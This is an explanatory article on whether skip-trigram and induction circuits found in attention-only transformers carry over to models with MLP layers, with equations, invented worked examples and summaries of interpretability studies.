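# How circuits found in attention-only transformers carry over to models with MLP layers

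## Attention heads, MLP layers and what it means for a circuit to transfer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform the information at each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and activations to try to work out which computations it performs. In this field, a circuit is a group of connected components that together produce some behaviour.

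*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, December 2021) describes two circuits in very small attention-only transformers, which had one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. Skip-trigram heads change the probability that token C follows the current token B when token A appears earlier in the text. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Ordinary language models also have MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and sit between the attention heads that would have to work together. It is therefore an open question how much of the 2021 account holds for ordinary models, and the answer depends on what it means for a circuit to carry over.

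### From a token to a prediction

Suppose a text contains the token "Barack". An embedding matrix, W_E, turns the token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The first attention layer computes a vector from the streams at this position and all earlier ones, and adds it to the stream at this position. The first MLP layer computes another vector from the stream at this position alone, and adds that too. The remaining layers do the same. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

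The equations in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) show that, after any layer, the residual stream equals the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added so far. The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so the logits are also a sum, with one term for each component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum to assign each head and each MLP layer its own direct contribution to a prediction.

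Addition also lets a head's output persist through later layers, and transfer depends on this. A vector that a head adds in layer 2 is still part of the residual stream in layer 10, unless a layer in between has added its negative. Two heads can therefore interact directly across an MLP layer, although the MLP layer adds its own output to what the later head receives.

### What an attention head computes

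Each attention layer contains several heads, typically twelve in the 2021 models. A head has four weight matrices: W_Q for queries, W_K for keys, W_V for values and W_O for the output. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The head first gives every earlier position j (and position i itself) a score:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Most implementations also divide by a constant. Softmax then turns the scores for position i into weights A_ij, which are positive and add up to one. The table of these weights is the head's attention pattern, A. With it the head computes its output at position i:

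output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

If a head at position 5 puts a weight of 0.9 on position 2 and 0.1 on position 5, it multiplies the residual stream vectors at both positions by W_O W_V and adds the results using those weights. Elhage and colleagues write this as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x. The tensor product ⊗ combines two separate operations. A mixes vectors across positions, and W_O W_V transforms each vector the same way at every position.

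Each attention head in a layer works independently of the others and adds its own output to the residual stream. This is harder to see in textbook descriptions, which stack the heads' results into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. But that matrix can be split into blocks, one per head, and the product is then the sum of each head's block, W_O, times that head's result.

An attention head consists of two circuits. The QK circuit, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines how strongly the head attends from one token to another. The OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. In a one-layer attention-only model, multiplying by the embedding and unembedding matrices turns both circuits into tables over pairs of tokens. W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E gives an attention score for every pair of tokens, and W_U W_O W_V W_E gives the effect of every attended token on every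 logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so a person can read individual entries but can't take in the whole table.

Softmax is the only nonlinear step in a head, and it affects only A. Elhage and colleagues use this in a thought experiment where they run the model on a text, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, every operation from tokens to logits is a multiplication by a fixed matrix or an addition, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens, however many attention layers the model has. One can then split a prediction into contributions from separate tokens and heads that add up exactly. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) states the same fact as a proposition that, for a fixed A, a layer's update is the composition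 of W_V, the mixing by A, and W_O, all of them linear. However, A depends on the text, so changing a token may change the patterns. The frozen model therefore shows what the heads moved, but one has to study the QK circuit to explain why they attended where they did.

### MLP layers, and why the 2021 study left them out

An MLP layer works on one position at a time:

MLP(x) = W_out g(W_in x)

The matrix W_in maps the stream vector to a list of numbers, usually four times as long, with one entry per neuron. The function g then acts on each entry separately. In the 2021 paper, g is GeLU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. W_out maps the list back to the size of the stream. Both matrix multiplications are linear, but g stays nonlinear even when the attention patterns are frozen. The layer's response to a sum of inputs is therefore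 generally not the sum of its responses to each, so the separation into paths fails at the MLP layer.

Full models contain one more nonlinear operation, layer normalisation, which subtracts a stream vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation of its entries, and applies a learned scale and offset before a layer reads the vector. Everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, because the size of the division depends on the vector itself. The 2021 models had layer normalisation, but the analysis set it aside as a varying scale factor on each path. This simplification seems fair for studying what models can do. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from every size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of language models, with a short round of further training, and the loss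 (the average penalty for wrong predictions) rose only slightly. The simplification is less accurate for measuring individual heads. In the original GPT-2 small, treating the scale factor as fixed put estimates of the heads' direct effects on the correct token's logit off by about 49 per cent on average.

Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers partly because attention heads had no counterpart in the vision models that earlier circuits research had studied, and isolating them allowed a cleaner mathematical treatment. They had also made much less progress in understanding MLP layers, and the paper calls this "a major weakness of our work". They could seldom form a convincing hypothesis about what a given neuron responded to. Most of the exceptions were about 5 per cent of the way into a model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. One third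 of a model's parameters are outside the MLP layers, but the group conceded that their method could cover less than that, since many attention heads interact with MLP layers. They were betting that full models still contain some circuits made up mainly of attention heads.

Ndubuaku and colleagues trained transformers with and without MLP layers under matched conditions. Deleting the MLP layers from a 20-layer model raised its loss by 0.47 nats, a large increase, but also removed 72 per cent of its parameters. When the researchers compared 20 attention-only layers with a 4-layer full model of equal size, about 24 million parameters each, the gap shrank to roughly 0.006 nats in the two pairs of runs that trained without trouble. The remaining gap was in predictions where the context helps little and the model must rely on facts stored in its weights. At this small scale, attention-only models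 are therefore reasonable language models. They are not necessarily good stand-ins for full models, because 20 layers of attention may reach nearly the same loss through quite different computations from 4 layers of both kinds. Researchers still use attention-only models because they are transparent. For example, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies models whose residual stream is strictly a sum of embeddings and head outputs.

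### How heads combine, and how to test what they do

A later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways. In Q-composition, the output enters the later head's queries and changes what that head matches against from the current position. In K-composition, which induction heads depend on, it enters the keys and changes which earlier positions match. In V-composition, it enters the values, so the later head passes on information the earlier head has already moved. Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern, but V-composition does not, and the two heads behave like one combined head whose OV matrix is the product of theirs.

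Elhage and colleagues measured composition from the weights. They multiplied the matrix the earlier head writes with by the matrix the later head reads with, then compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. The score runs from 0 to 1. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extended it to full models, including several sizes of GPT-2, and found that 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs scored far from chance, some much higher and others much lower. So the geometry that composition needs is common in models with MLP layers. However, the score measures a channel that the weights permit, which may carry very little when the model processes real text.

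Researchers test whether a component matters in use by ablating it and observing what changes. They set its output to zero, or replace it with an average or with the output from a different text. Wang sorted heads into groups by the strength of their connections and ablated one group that contained all five of the model's known induction heads. The model lost 94.7 per cent of its ability to copy from the context. This ablation shows that copying depends on those heads, but not how they do it. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because another component may take over its work.

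### Three senses of transfer

The claim that a circuit carries over from attention-only models to full models could mean that the behaviour reappears, for instance that the full model also continues a repeated sequence. Running the model on suitable texts tests this. A stronger claim is that the same mechanism produces the behaviour, with heads that attend and write in the same way and are connected by the same kind of composition. Testing this requires examining attention patterns, weights and connections. The claim could also mean that the circuit accounts for the same share of the model's performance as before, which requires ablating the circuit and comparing its contribution with everything else the model does.

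An invented example shows how far behaviour, mechanism and the circuit's share in the prediction can diverge. Suppose two models read a text that contains "Barack Obama" once and ends with a second "Barack", and both predict "Obama". In the first model, an induction head finds the earlier "Barack" and copies the token that followed it. In the second, the embedding of "Barack" passes along the residual stream directly to the unembedding, and the product W_U W_E gives "Obama" a high logit after "Barack" whatever the rest of the text contains. (Elhage and colleagues use this pair of names to illustrate what the direct path stores.) The behaviour has transferred without the mechanism, and the induction circuit contributes nothing to the second model's prediction. Testing both models on a repeated sequence of random tokens would reveal the difference, because stored statistics don't help there.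 If the second model also had an induction head that added 1 to the logit of "Obama" while the direct path added 5, the mechanism would be present but have only a small share in the prediction.

Real networks also diverge in this way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture on a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. All six were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate. They replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from another prompt and searched for the smallest set of heads that carried the answer. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the others needed two. Under a stricter threshold, even models that differed only in their random training seed needed different numbers of heads. A different head count might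 still mean one algorithm spread over more parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a clearer case, in which small changes to the training set-up led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", for the same arithmetic task. Full models can differ in more ways because their circuits can include whole MLP layers, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats as components alongside attention heads.

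How similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same is partly a matter of convention. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which components of two models can correspond: their function, their position in the network, when they appear in training, their relations to other components, and their geometry in the weights. Function is his minimal standard, and it is stricter than requiring the same behaviour because particular heads must do a particular job. For the induction circuit, relations matter most, because an induction head's attention pattern depends on another head that copies information from each token into the next position. Exact position matters least, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott's list doesn't include how much a circuit contributes to performance,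 so two models could correspond in all five respects even if one relied on the circuit far less.

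## Skip-trigram heads, with and without an MLP layer

A transformer with no attention or MLP layers consists of an embedding and an unembedding. Its logits are W_U W_E applied to the current token. Nothing connects the current position to earlier ones, so the model can at best approximate bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another. One attention layer is enough to add skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues derived them using path expansion, which rewrites the one-layer attention-only model as a sum of separate paths from tokens to logits.

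### The path expansion of a one-layer model

Let t_i be the token at position i, written as a vector with a 1 in the entry for that token and 0 everywhere else. For each head h, write W_QK^h for W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV^h for W_O W_V. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the model is a product of three stages. Read from right to left, these are the embedding, the attention layer (which keeps the residual stream and adds every head's output to it) and the unembedding:

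T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Id is the identity. On the left of ⊗ it means that nothing moves between positions. Multiplying out the brackets gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

With twelve heads there are thirteen terms, one for each path from tokens to logits. At a single position i the equation becomes

logits(i) = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

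The first term is the direct path, which was the entire zero-layer model. Its values differ from those in that model because the heads now account for some of the same regularities, leaving the direct path to model the remainder.

Each remaining term belongs to one head. The head's attention pattern A^h comes from the scores t_iᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E t_j and a contribution from position. The 2021 models add position vectors to the residual stream only when computing queries and keys, so position can change where a head attends but not what it writes. A few heads in the one-layer models attended mainly by position, including one that attended to either the current token or the one before it.

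### Reading a skip-trigram from two tables

Two table entries describe how a head handles the pattern A … B C. The QK entry gives the score for attending from B to A, and the OV entry gives the effect of A on the logit of C. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head's contribution to the logit of C is the weight on A times the OV entry.

One of the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found this way was "Israel … K" followed by "nes". It makes sense because the Israeli parliament is called the Knesset, and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "Knesset" after the K. The score for attending from "K" to "Israel" is high, and attending to "Israel" greatly increases the logit of "nes".

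Both tables can mislead. Softmax compares only scores that start from the same position, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the attention weights, so a score of 5 from "K" and a score of 5 from "the" may not give similar weights. A head may also have an entry near zero for a token simply because another head already produces the needed effect.

### Copying heads and the eigenvalue test

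Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copied. In a copying head, the OV circuit raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to, and the QK circuit restricts attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. In LaTeX, a typesetting language, for example, one head attended from a dollar sign and backslash to an earlier "lambda" and predicted "lambda" again. Other heads copied words that can be tokenized in two ways. The name "Ralph" is usually one token that includes the space before it, but at the start of a paragraph, with no space before it, it is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" to an earlier whole "Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph". All these heads rely on stored statistics about which tokens can follow the current one, whereas induction heads, which need a second layer, use what followed the current token earlier in the same text.

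The OV tables have billions of entries, too many to read through, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to count copying heads. If M is a head's OV table, an eigenvector v is a combination of tokens that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv. When the eigenvalue λ is positive, attending to that combination, which might be plural words or different capitalisations of one word, raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is unlikely to have arisen by chance. Computing the eigenvalues takes little compute, because the table passes through the head's 64 dimensions and its non-zero eigenvalues are those of a 64-by-64 matrix. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with the group's reading of the tables.

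Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token raises its own logit. Suppose that attending to token X changes the logit of X by −1 and that of Y by −2, while attending to token Y changes them by +4 and +5. The table of these changes has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet attending to X lowers its own logit. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other. The eigenvalues of any such table add up to the sum of its diagonal entries (here 1 + 3 = −1 + 5), so positive eigenvalues show only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

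Elhage and colleagues also examined the diagonal itself, and how often a token raised its own logit more than any other token's. These measures agreed, but none seemed to them a fully reliable definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that picked up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and verb forms. Whether this counts as copying depends on how copying is defined.

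### The error built into a single head

A head's effect on a skip-trigram is a product of two factors. If a is the earlier token, b the current one and c the next one, it has the form

f(a, b, c) = f1(a, b) · f2(a, c)

The attention weight f1 does not depend on the next token, and the OV entry f2 does not depend on the current token. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The table uses invented numbers, with an attention weight of 0.8 and an OV entry of 5 for both "mind" and "bay".

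| Current token, with "keep" earlier | Weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| at | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

The head raises the logits for the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" by exactly as much as for the real phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Adding 4 to a token's logit multiplies its probability by about 55 relative to any token whose logit stays the same, so this mistake could matter for the model's predictions.

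Choosing other weights doesn't remove the errors. For any values of f1 and f2, the product of the two wanted contributions equals the product of the two unwanted ones, so if the wanted contributions stay fixed, reducing one error increases the other. For example, if the weights were 0.8 for "in" and 0.4 for "at", and the OV entries were 5 for "mind" and 10 for "bay", then "in mind" and "at bay" would still gain 4 each, but "in bay" would gain 8 and "at mind" would gain 2.

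A one-layer attention-only model can compensate for the error in two ways. The direct path can lower the logit of "bay" after "in" by 4, but this applies in every text, with or without "keep". Alternatively, the model can use two heads, one that attends to "keep" only from "in" and writes "mind", and another that attends to it only from "at" and writes "bay". This fixes the error for this pair of phrases but takes two of the twelve heads, and a language has many such phrases. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this type in the expanded weights and thought that sharing a head was probably a good tradeoff overall.

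*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) attributes the error to standard attention scoring tokens in pairs, and proposes an attention layer that also scores them in groups of three. Ordinary models don't have this layer, but their MLP layers can combine a head's output with the token at the current position.

### What one neuron adds

An appendix to the 2021 paper applies the same expansion to a neuron's input in a one-layer full model, again without layer normalisation and biases:

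a_pre(i) = W_in W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · W_in W_OV^h W_E t_j

This is the equation for the logits with W_in in place of W_U. The table W_in W_E gives the effect of each current token on each neuron, and for each head the table W_in W_OV^h W_E gives the effect of each attended token. Each neuron therefore has a separate set of weights for each attention head. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a neuron in an image-recognition network, which has a separate set of weights for each relative position in the image. Everything after the nonlinear function g is linear, so the product W_U W_out gives the effect of each neuron on each logit.

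We now add one neuron to the invented example. For simplicity, its function g is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The current token "in" adds 1 to the neuron's input, attending to "keep" with a weight of 0.8 adds another 1, and a constant bias subtracts 1.

| Context | From the current token | From attention | Bias | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
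| "keep" earlier, now "in" | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| "keep" earlier, now "at" | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| no "keep", now "in" | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| no "keep", now "at" | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the neuron's output weight for "bay" is −4. After "keep … in", the head adds 4 to the logit for "bay" and the neuron subtracts 4, so they cancel. After "keep … at", the neuron is inactive, so the increase remains. The direct path couldn't make this correction without lowering "bay" after every "in". A second neuron, which responds to "keep" together with "at", can remove the unwanted 4 from "mind".

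The correction depends on the ReLU. Without it, the outputs in the table would be 1, 0, 0 and −1, so "in" would add 1 whether or not "keep" appeared earlier. The two tokens would then affect the neuron's output separately, and the neuron could not respond specifically to their combination.

Adding an MLP layer therefore keeps all the paths of the attention-only model and adds the neurons' contributions to them. But the table W_U W_OV^h W_E no longer gives the whole effect of attending to a token. In the example, the head's own path contributes +4 to "bay" in both versions of the model, but the net effect after "keep … in" is +4 without the MLP layer and 0 with it.

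Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, studied this interaction in a one-layer transformer with 22 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Instead of an ordinary MLP layer, the model had a bilinear one, where each neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input, (w·x)(v·x). If x is the sum of a part e from the current token and a part h from attention, the product contains the cross terms (w·e)(v·h) and (w·h)(v·e). One can therefore read directly from the weights how a current token and an attended token act together.

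When the next token was a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest such weights for one head matched one type of skip-trigram: a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", then a comma or colon, then the quotation mark. The MLP layer reinforced a skip-trigram here, but Pearce and colleagues also found signs of cancellation. They split the layer's effect on a chosen output into separate directions, some of which raise the output's logit while others lower it. For the word "swim", one strong direction lowered the logit when the context contained words related to swimming, and the same pattern was common for other words. They hypothesize that this direction cancels skip-trigram predictions already in the residual stream, so that more specific predictions from the MLP layer can replace them. This is the closest known parallel in a trained model to the invented neuron, but they inferred the cancellation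 from the weights and did not test it by removing the direction.

### Competition for attention

The description of a one-layer model as a set of skip-trigrams has a further weakness, which has nothing to do with MLP layers. Because a head's attention weights add up to one, attending more to one token means attending less to the others. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, showed that this lets a one-layer attention-only model do something that no sum of skip-trigrams can. His task has only four possible strings:

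ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

The model receives the first three letters and must predict the fourth. T and F are equally likely given only the first letter or only the second.

Suppose each earlier letter X contributes a fixed amount s(X) to the difference between the logits of T and F. The first and last strings require s(A) + s(C) and s(B) + s(D) to be positive, so the sum of all four values must be positive. The middle two strings require s(A) + s(D) and s(B) + s(C) to be negative, so the same sum must also be negative, which is a contradiction. Adding a contribution from Q doesn't help, because Q is the current token in every string.

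Two heads solve the task. From Q, the first head gives B a very large attention score, A and Q very negative ones, and C and D a score of zero. It writes nothing when it attends to B, raises the logit of T when it attends to C, and raises the logit of F when it attends to D. In a string that starts with B, nearly all the attention goes to B and the head has no effect. In a string that starts with A, the attention goes to the second letter and the head writes the correct answer. The second head has no effect when the string starts with A. When it starts with B, the head raises the logit of F if the second letter is C and the logit of T if it is D.

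The first head's OV table shows nothing about B, although B determines whether the head does anything. In Shlegeris's more realistic example, a head makes related nouns more likely in news articles, but in Python code it attends strongly to programming keywords and writes nothing. Someone reading the head's skip-trigrams would not notice that they don't apply in code. He concluded that understanding an individual weight in these models requires knowing the other weights and the kind of text the model processes.

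Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, agreed with the mathematics and found the example clarifying, but still thought skip-trigrams were the right units. He described the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams and compared it to proteins, which tend to bind to one another even though a stronger binder can block a weaker one. He also preferred explanations that don't depend on a particular kind of text, because those are the ones that might predict how a model behaves on unfamiliar input. The two positions are mathematically compatible, since the tables list a head's tendencies correctly, but predicting what happens on a given text also requires the softmax over all its tokens. How much this matters for models trained on real language is an empirical question. According to Shlegeris, participants in a Redwood research programme found that bigrams and skip-trigrams described such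 a model moderately well, but he gave no figures.

Competition between tokens can be weak when a head spreads its attention over many of them. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studies heads of this kind in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has MLP layers. Softmax divides each exponentiated attention score by the sum of all of them. If a head attends broadly and its scores depend only weakly on which tokens are present, this sum hardly changes between similar texts. Treating it as a constant makes each token's contribution nearly independent of the others, as the skip-trigram description assumes.

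Gibson took the totals for six such heads from one sample text and used the expansion of a neuron's input to estimate how every vocabulary item affects every first-layer neuron. These estimates assume that the current token is "the" and that it sits in the middle of the context. Gibson found hundreds of neurons this way that respond to general properties of the surrounding text. One distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, with words such as "British", "favour" and "centre" pushing its input in one direction and "color", "program" and "center" in the other. Approximating the attention patterns, a separate step, typically misplaced about 5 per cent of the attention. Assuming a constant total was less accurate for heads that favour very common words like "the". Program code contains few of these words and produced outliers in two of the six heads.

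Skip-trigram heads in a model with MLP layers have the same equations as those in an attention-only model, but much of their effect passes through neurons. For example, the individual skip-trigrams that contribute to the Commonwealth neuron need not help predict the next token. The heads summarize the context, and the MLP layer turns that summary into something later layers can use.

### Skip-trigrams in full models

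The direct path also has a different role in a full model. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) found that fully trained language models of up to one billion parameters contain small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions by themselves. Some sets had less than 0.2 per cent of the model's parameters, and removing the sets made the models perform much worse. Most of the weights in these sets were in the first MLP layer, so full models still make bigram predictions, but not mainly through W_U W_E. Two groups have also looked for skip-trigrams in models with MLP layers.

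In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable property of the text. Only a few features are active at once. Each head had 2,048 output features, and for its input they used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features. They then searched for rules of the form "[k] … [q]", in which an output feature becomes active when input feature q is present at the current token and input feature k is present at an earlier one.

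The search uses one score for each of the head's two circuits. The value score measures how strongly a key feature k activates the output feature through W_V, and the attention score measures how strongly a query feature q attends to k. There are about 600 million possible pairs of input features, so Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their measured influence on a small set of texts. One first-layer feature, for example, had a single dominant rule, "If … then". Another responded to many combinations of car-related words, such as "vehicle … cruise", and needed a longer list of rules.

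For most of the features Friedman and colleagues sampled, about 100 of these rules predicted well whether the feature was active. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the predictions for them were worse. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it, and random texts seldom contain near misses. The results therefore don't show how well the rules perform on pairs like "keep … in" and "keep … at", where the head's prediction may differ from the correct phrase.

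Friedman and colleagues also found the competition that Shlegeris had described. A head in the first layer has a feature for the pattern "://" followed later by "com", as in a web address. The word "twitter" receives a higher attention score from "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is close to zero. When "twitter" is present, it draws attention away from "://", which suppresses the feature. They call this an absence rule because the feature's activity partly indicates that a word is missing. Using a rough criterion, they found a distractor like "twitter" for more than a quarter of features in the first layer and for a majority across the model.

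Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the feature was less active in them on average. To check that the distractor was responsible, the researchers put one to four copies of it in front of texts that matched first-layer rules. Activity fell further as they added more copies. This test is better evidence than the weights alone, and it means that a list of positive skip-trigrams gives an incomplete description of heads in a full model too.

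A third kind of rule depends on how often a word occurs. One first-layer feature tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times. A head can count in this way because tokens compete for its attention. In an invented example, suppose the token at the start of the text and every occurrence of "games" have equal attention scores, and all other tokens receive negligible attention. One occurrence then receives half of the attention, two together receive two thirds, and three receive three quarters.

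These rules closely resemble the 2021 skip-trigrams but differ in what they connect. In the first layer, the input features correspond to tokens, so "If … then" is a pattern of two words. In later layers, the input features are built by earlier attention and MLP layers, and Friedman and colleagues can trace them back to words only approximately, by ignoring the MLP layers in between. The rules also predict a feature of the head's output rather than the next token. The results support the claim that the same mechanism operates in GPT-2 small, especially in its first layer, but they do not show how much it contributes to the model's predictions.

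### One rule, several heads

Reading a skip-trigram from one head's tables assumes that the rule belongs to that head. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports preliminary results from alternatives tested at Anthropic in 2025. The researchers first trained a replacement layer with many more heads to produce the same output as the original attention layer. They penalised the sizes of W_QK and W_OV to encourage simple heads. In theory, this penalty favours splitting independent skip-trigrams into separate heads, each with rank-one QK and OV matrices. A rank-one OV matrix can respond to only one direction and write only one, which is enough for a single skip-trigram.

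Some heads in the replacement layer implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction. But the results were messy, and the group did not report how many heads were interpretable. They suspected that the training set-up caused this and moved on to a method that was easier to train.

This method, the multitoken transcoder, extends transcoders to attention. Ordinary transcoders imitate MLP layers. In the multitoken version, an encoder computes which features are active at each position. Each feature then moves to later positions according to its own attention pattern, which is a weighted mixture of the original heads' patterns. A decoder turns the features that arrive at a position into an output vector. The group trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer language model. Many features had clear attention patterns, including one that attended to surprising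 items, such as the few 2s in a list of mostly 1s.

Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which every feature had to use the pattern of a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and those features more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. The group considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition, the idea that a model spreads one attention feature over several heads. If that is right, the tables of any one head show only part of a rule. The group also found that the sizes of feature groups varied smoothly, with no natural boundary between skip-trigrams and copying. They had expected skip-trigrams, which move one piece of information, to form many small groups and copying to form a few large ones.

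Researchers disagree about what counts as attention superposition. In an earlier toy example, one head predicts the output of several skip-trigrams, and a second head cancels the prediction when the attended token is the wrong one. One objection is that each head has its own task, so the example looks more like a complex feature built from simple ones than one feature spread across heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes a different toy model, intended to show that training can favour a truly distributed representation. The comparison with single-head features doesn't resolve the disagreement, because several heads would improve the imitation under either interpretation.

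Multitoken transcoders also leave out half of the skip-trigram mechanism. They take the attention patterns from the original model, so they describe what moves between tokens but not why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues regard explaining those patterns as the main unsolved problem.

### What the errors cost

Elhage and colleagues asked how much the skip-trigram errors increase loss, and whether they persist in larger models, where other components might partly hide them. Neither question appears to have a published numerical answer. The matched comparison by Ndubuaku and colleagues can't provide one, because its attention-only models had 20 layers and so had other ways to correct a single head's errors.

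It is hard to measure how much these errors increase the loss. A researcher first has to decide which table entries are errors, and that depends on the text. The phrase "in bay" is wrong after "keep" in most English prose but might be right in a warehouse inventory. In a full model, the researcher also has to separate the head's error from the correction. If they deleted the unwanted 4 that the head in the invented example adds to "bay", the neuron would still subtract 4, leaving "bay" too low. The resulting change in loss would not show how much the head's error had increased the loss, because the neuron was already cancelling it.

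## The induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* repeats the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". At a later "urs", an induction head can predict "ley" by finding the earlier "urs" and copying the token after it. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in the second layer of two-layer attention-only models, each relying on a previous-token head in the first layer.

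### The circuit on four tokens

Suppose a text reads A B C A, so induction predicts B next. A special start token comes before the text, as in the 2021 models. The weights below are invented.

The previous-token head, in the first layer, scores positions by their distance from the current one. The previous position scores 2.2 higher than the current position, and all others score low enough to ignore. Softmax turns this gap into weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The head's OV circuit then writes the identities of the attended tokens into a part of the residual stream that the embeddings leave free. At B, this part holds 0.9 of A and 0.1 of B, and the stream still contains the embedding of B.

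The induction head, in the second layer, forms its query at the final A from the embedding of A and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The attention score for each position is 6 times the amount of A in the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote to.

| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Score from the final A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
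| 0 | start | 1.0 start | 0 | 0.004 |
| 1 | A | 0.9 start, 0.1 A | 0.6 | 0.008 |
| 2 | B | 0.9 A, 0.1 B | 5.4 | 0.975 |
| 3 | C | 0.9 B, 0.1 C | 0 | 0.004 |
| 4 | A | 0.9 C, 0.1 A | 0.6 | 0.008 |

The head's OV circuit reads the embedding of each attended token and adds 4 times the attention weight to that token's logit. B's logit rises by 3.9, A's by 0.06 and C's by 0.02. If the three logits were equal before, the probability of B rises from one third to about 96 per cent. The circuit works because the key at position 2 identifies the token before B, while the value, which comes from a different part of the same vector, identifies B.

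*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, assembles the circuit from the same steps. It also distinguishes predicting the most recent continuation of the current token from predicting the most frequent one. The two can differ when the token has appeared more than once before. In A B A B A C A, the most recent continuation of A is C and the most frequent is B. The simple head above gives equal scores to both Bs and to C, so it raises the logit of B twice as much as that of C. To favour the most recent match, it would need to score later positions slightly higher.

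Longer texts require larger scores. A position with a score of 5.4 receives 97.5 per cent of the attention among these five positions, but among 2,048 positions, the context length of the 2021 models, it would receive only about 10 per cent if all the others scored zero. With a score of 10, it would receive 91 per cent. The required gap between the highest score and the others grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so the head can still concentrate its attention on one position in a long text if its weights are large enough.

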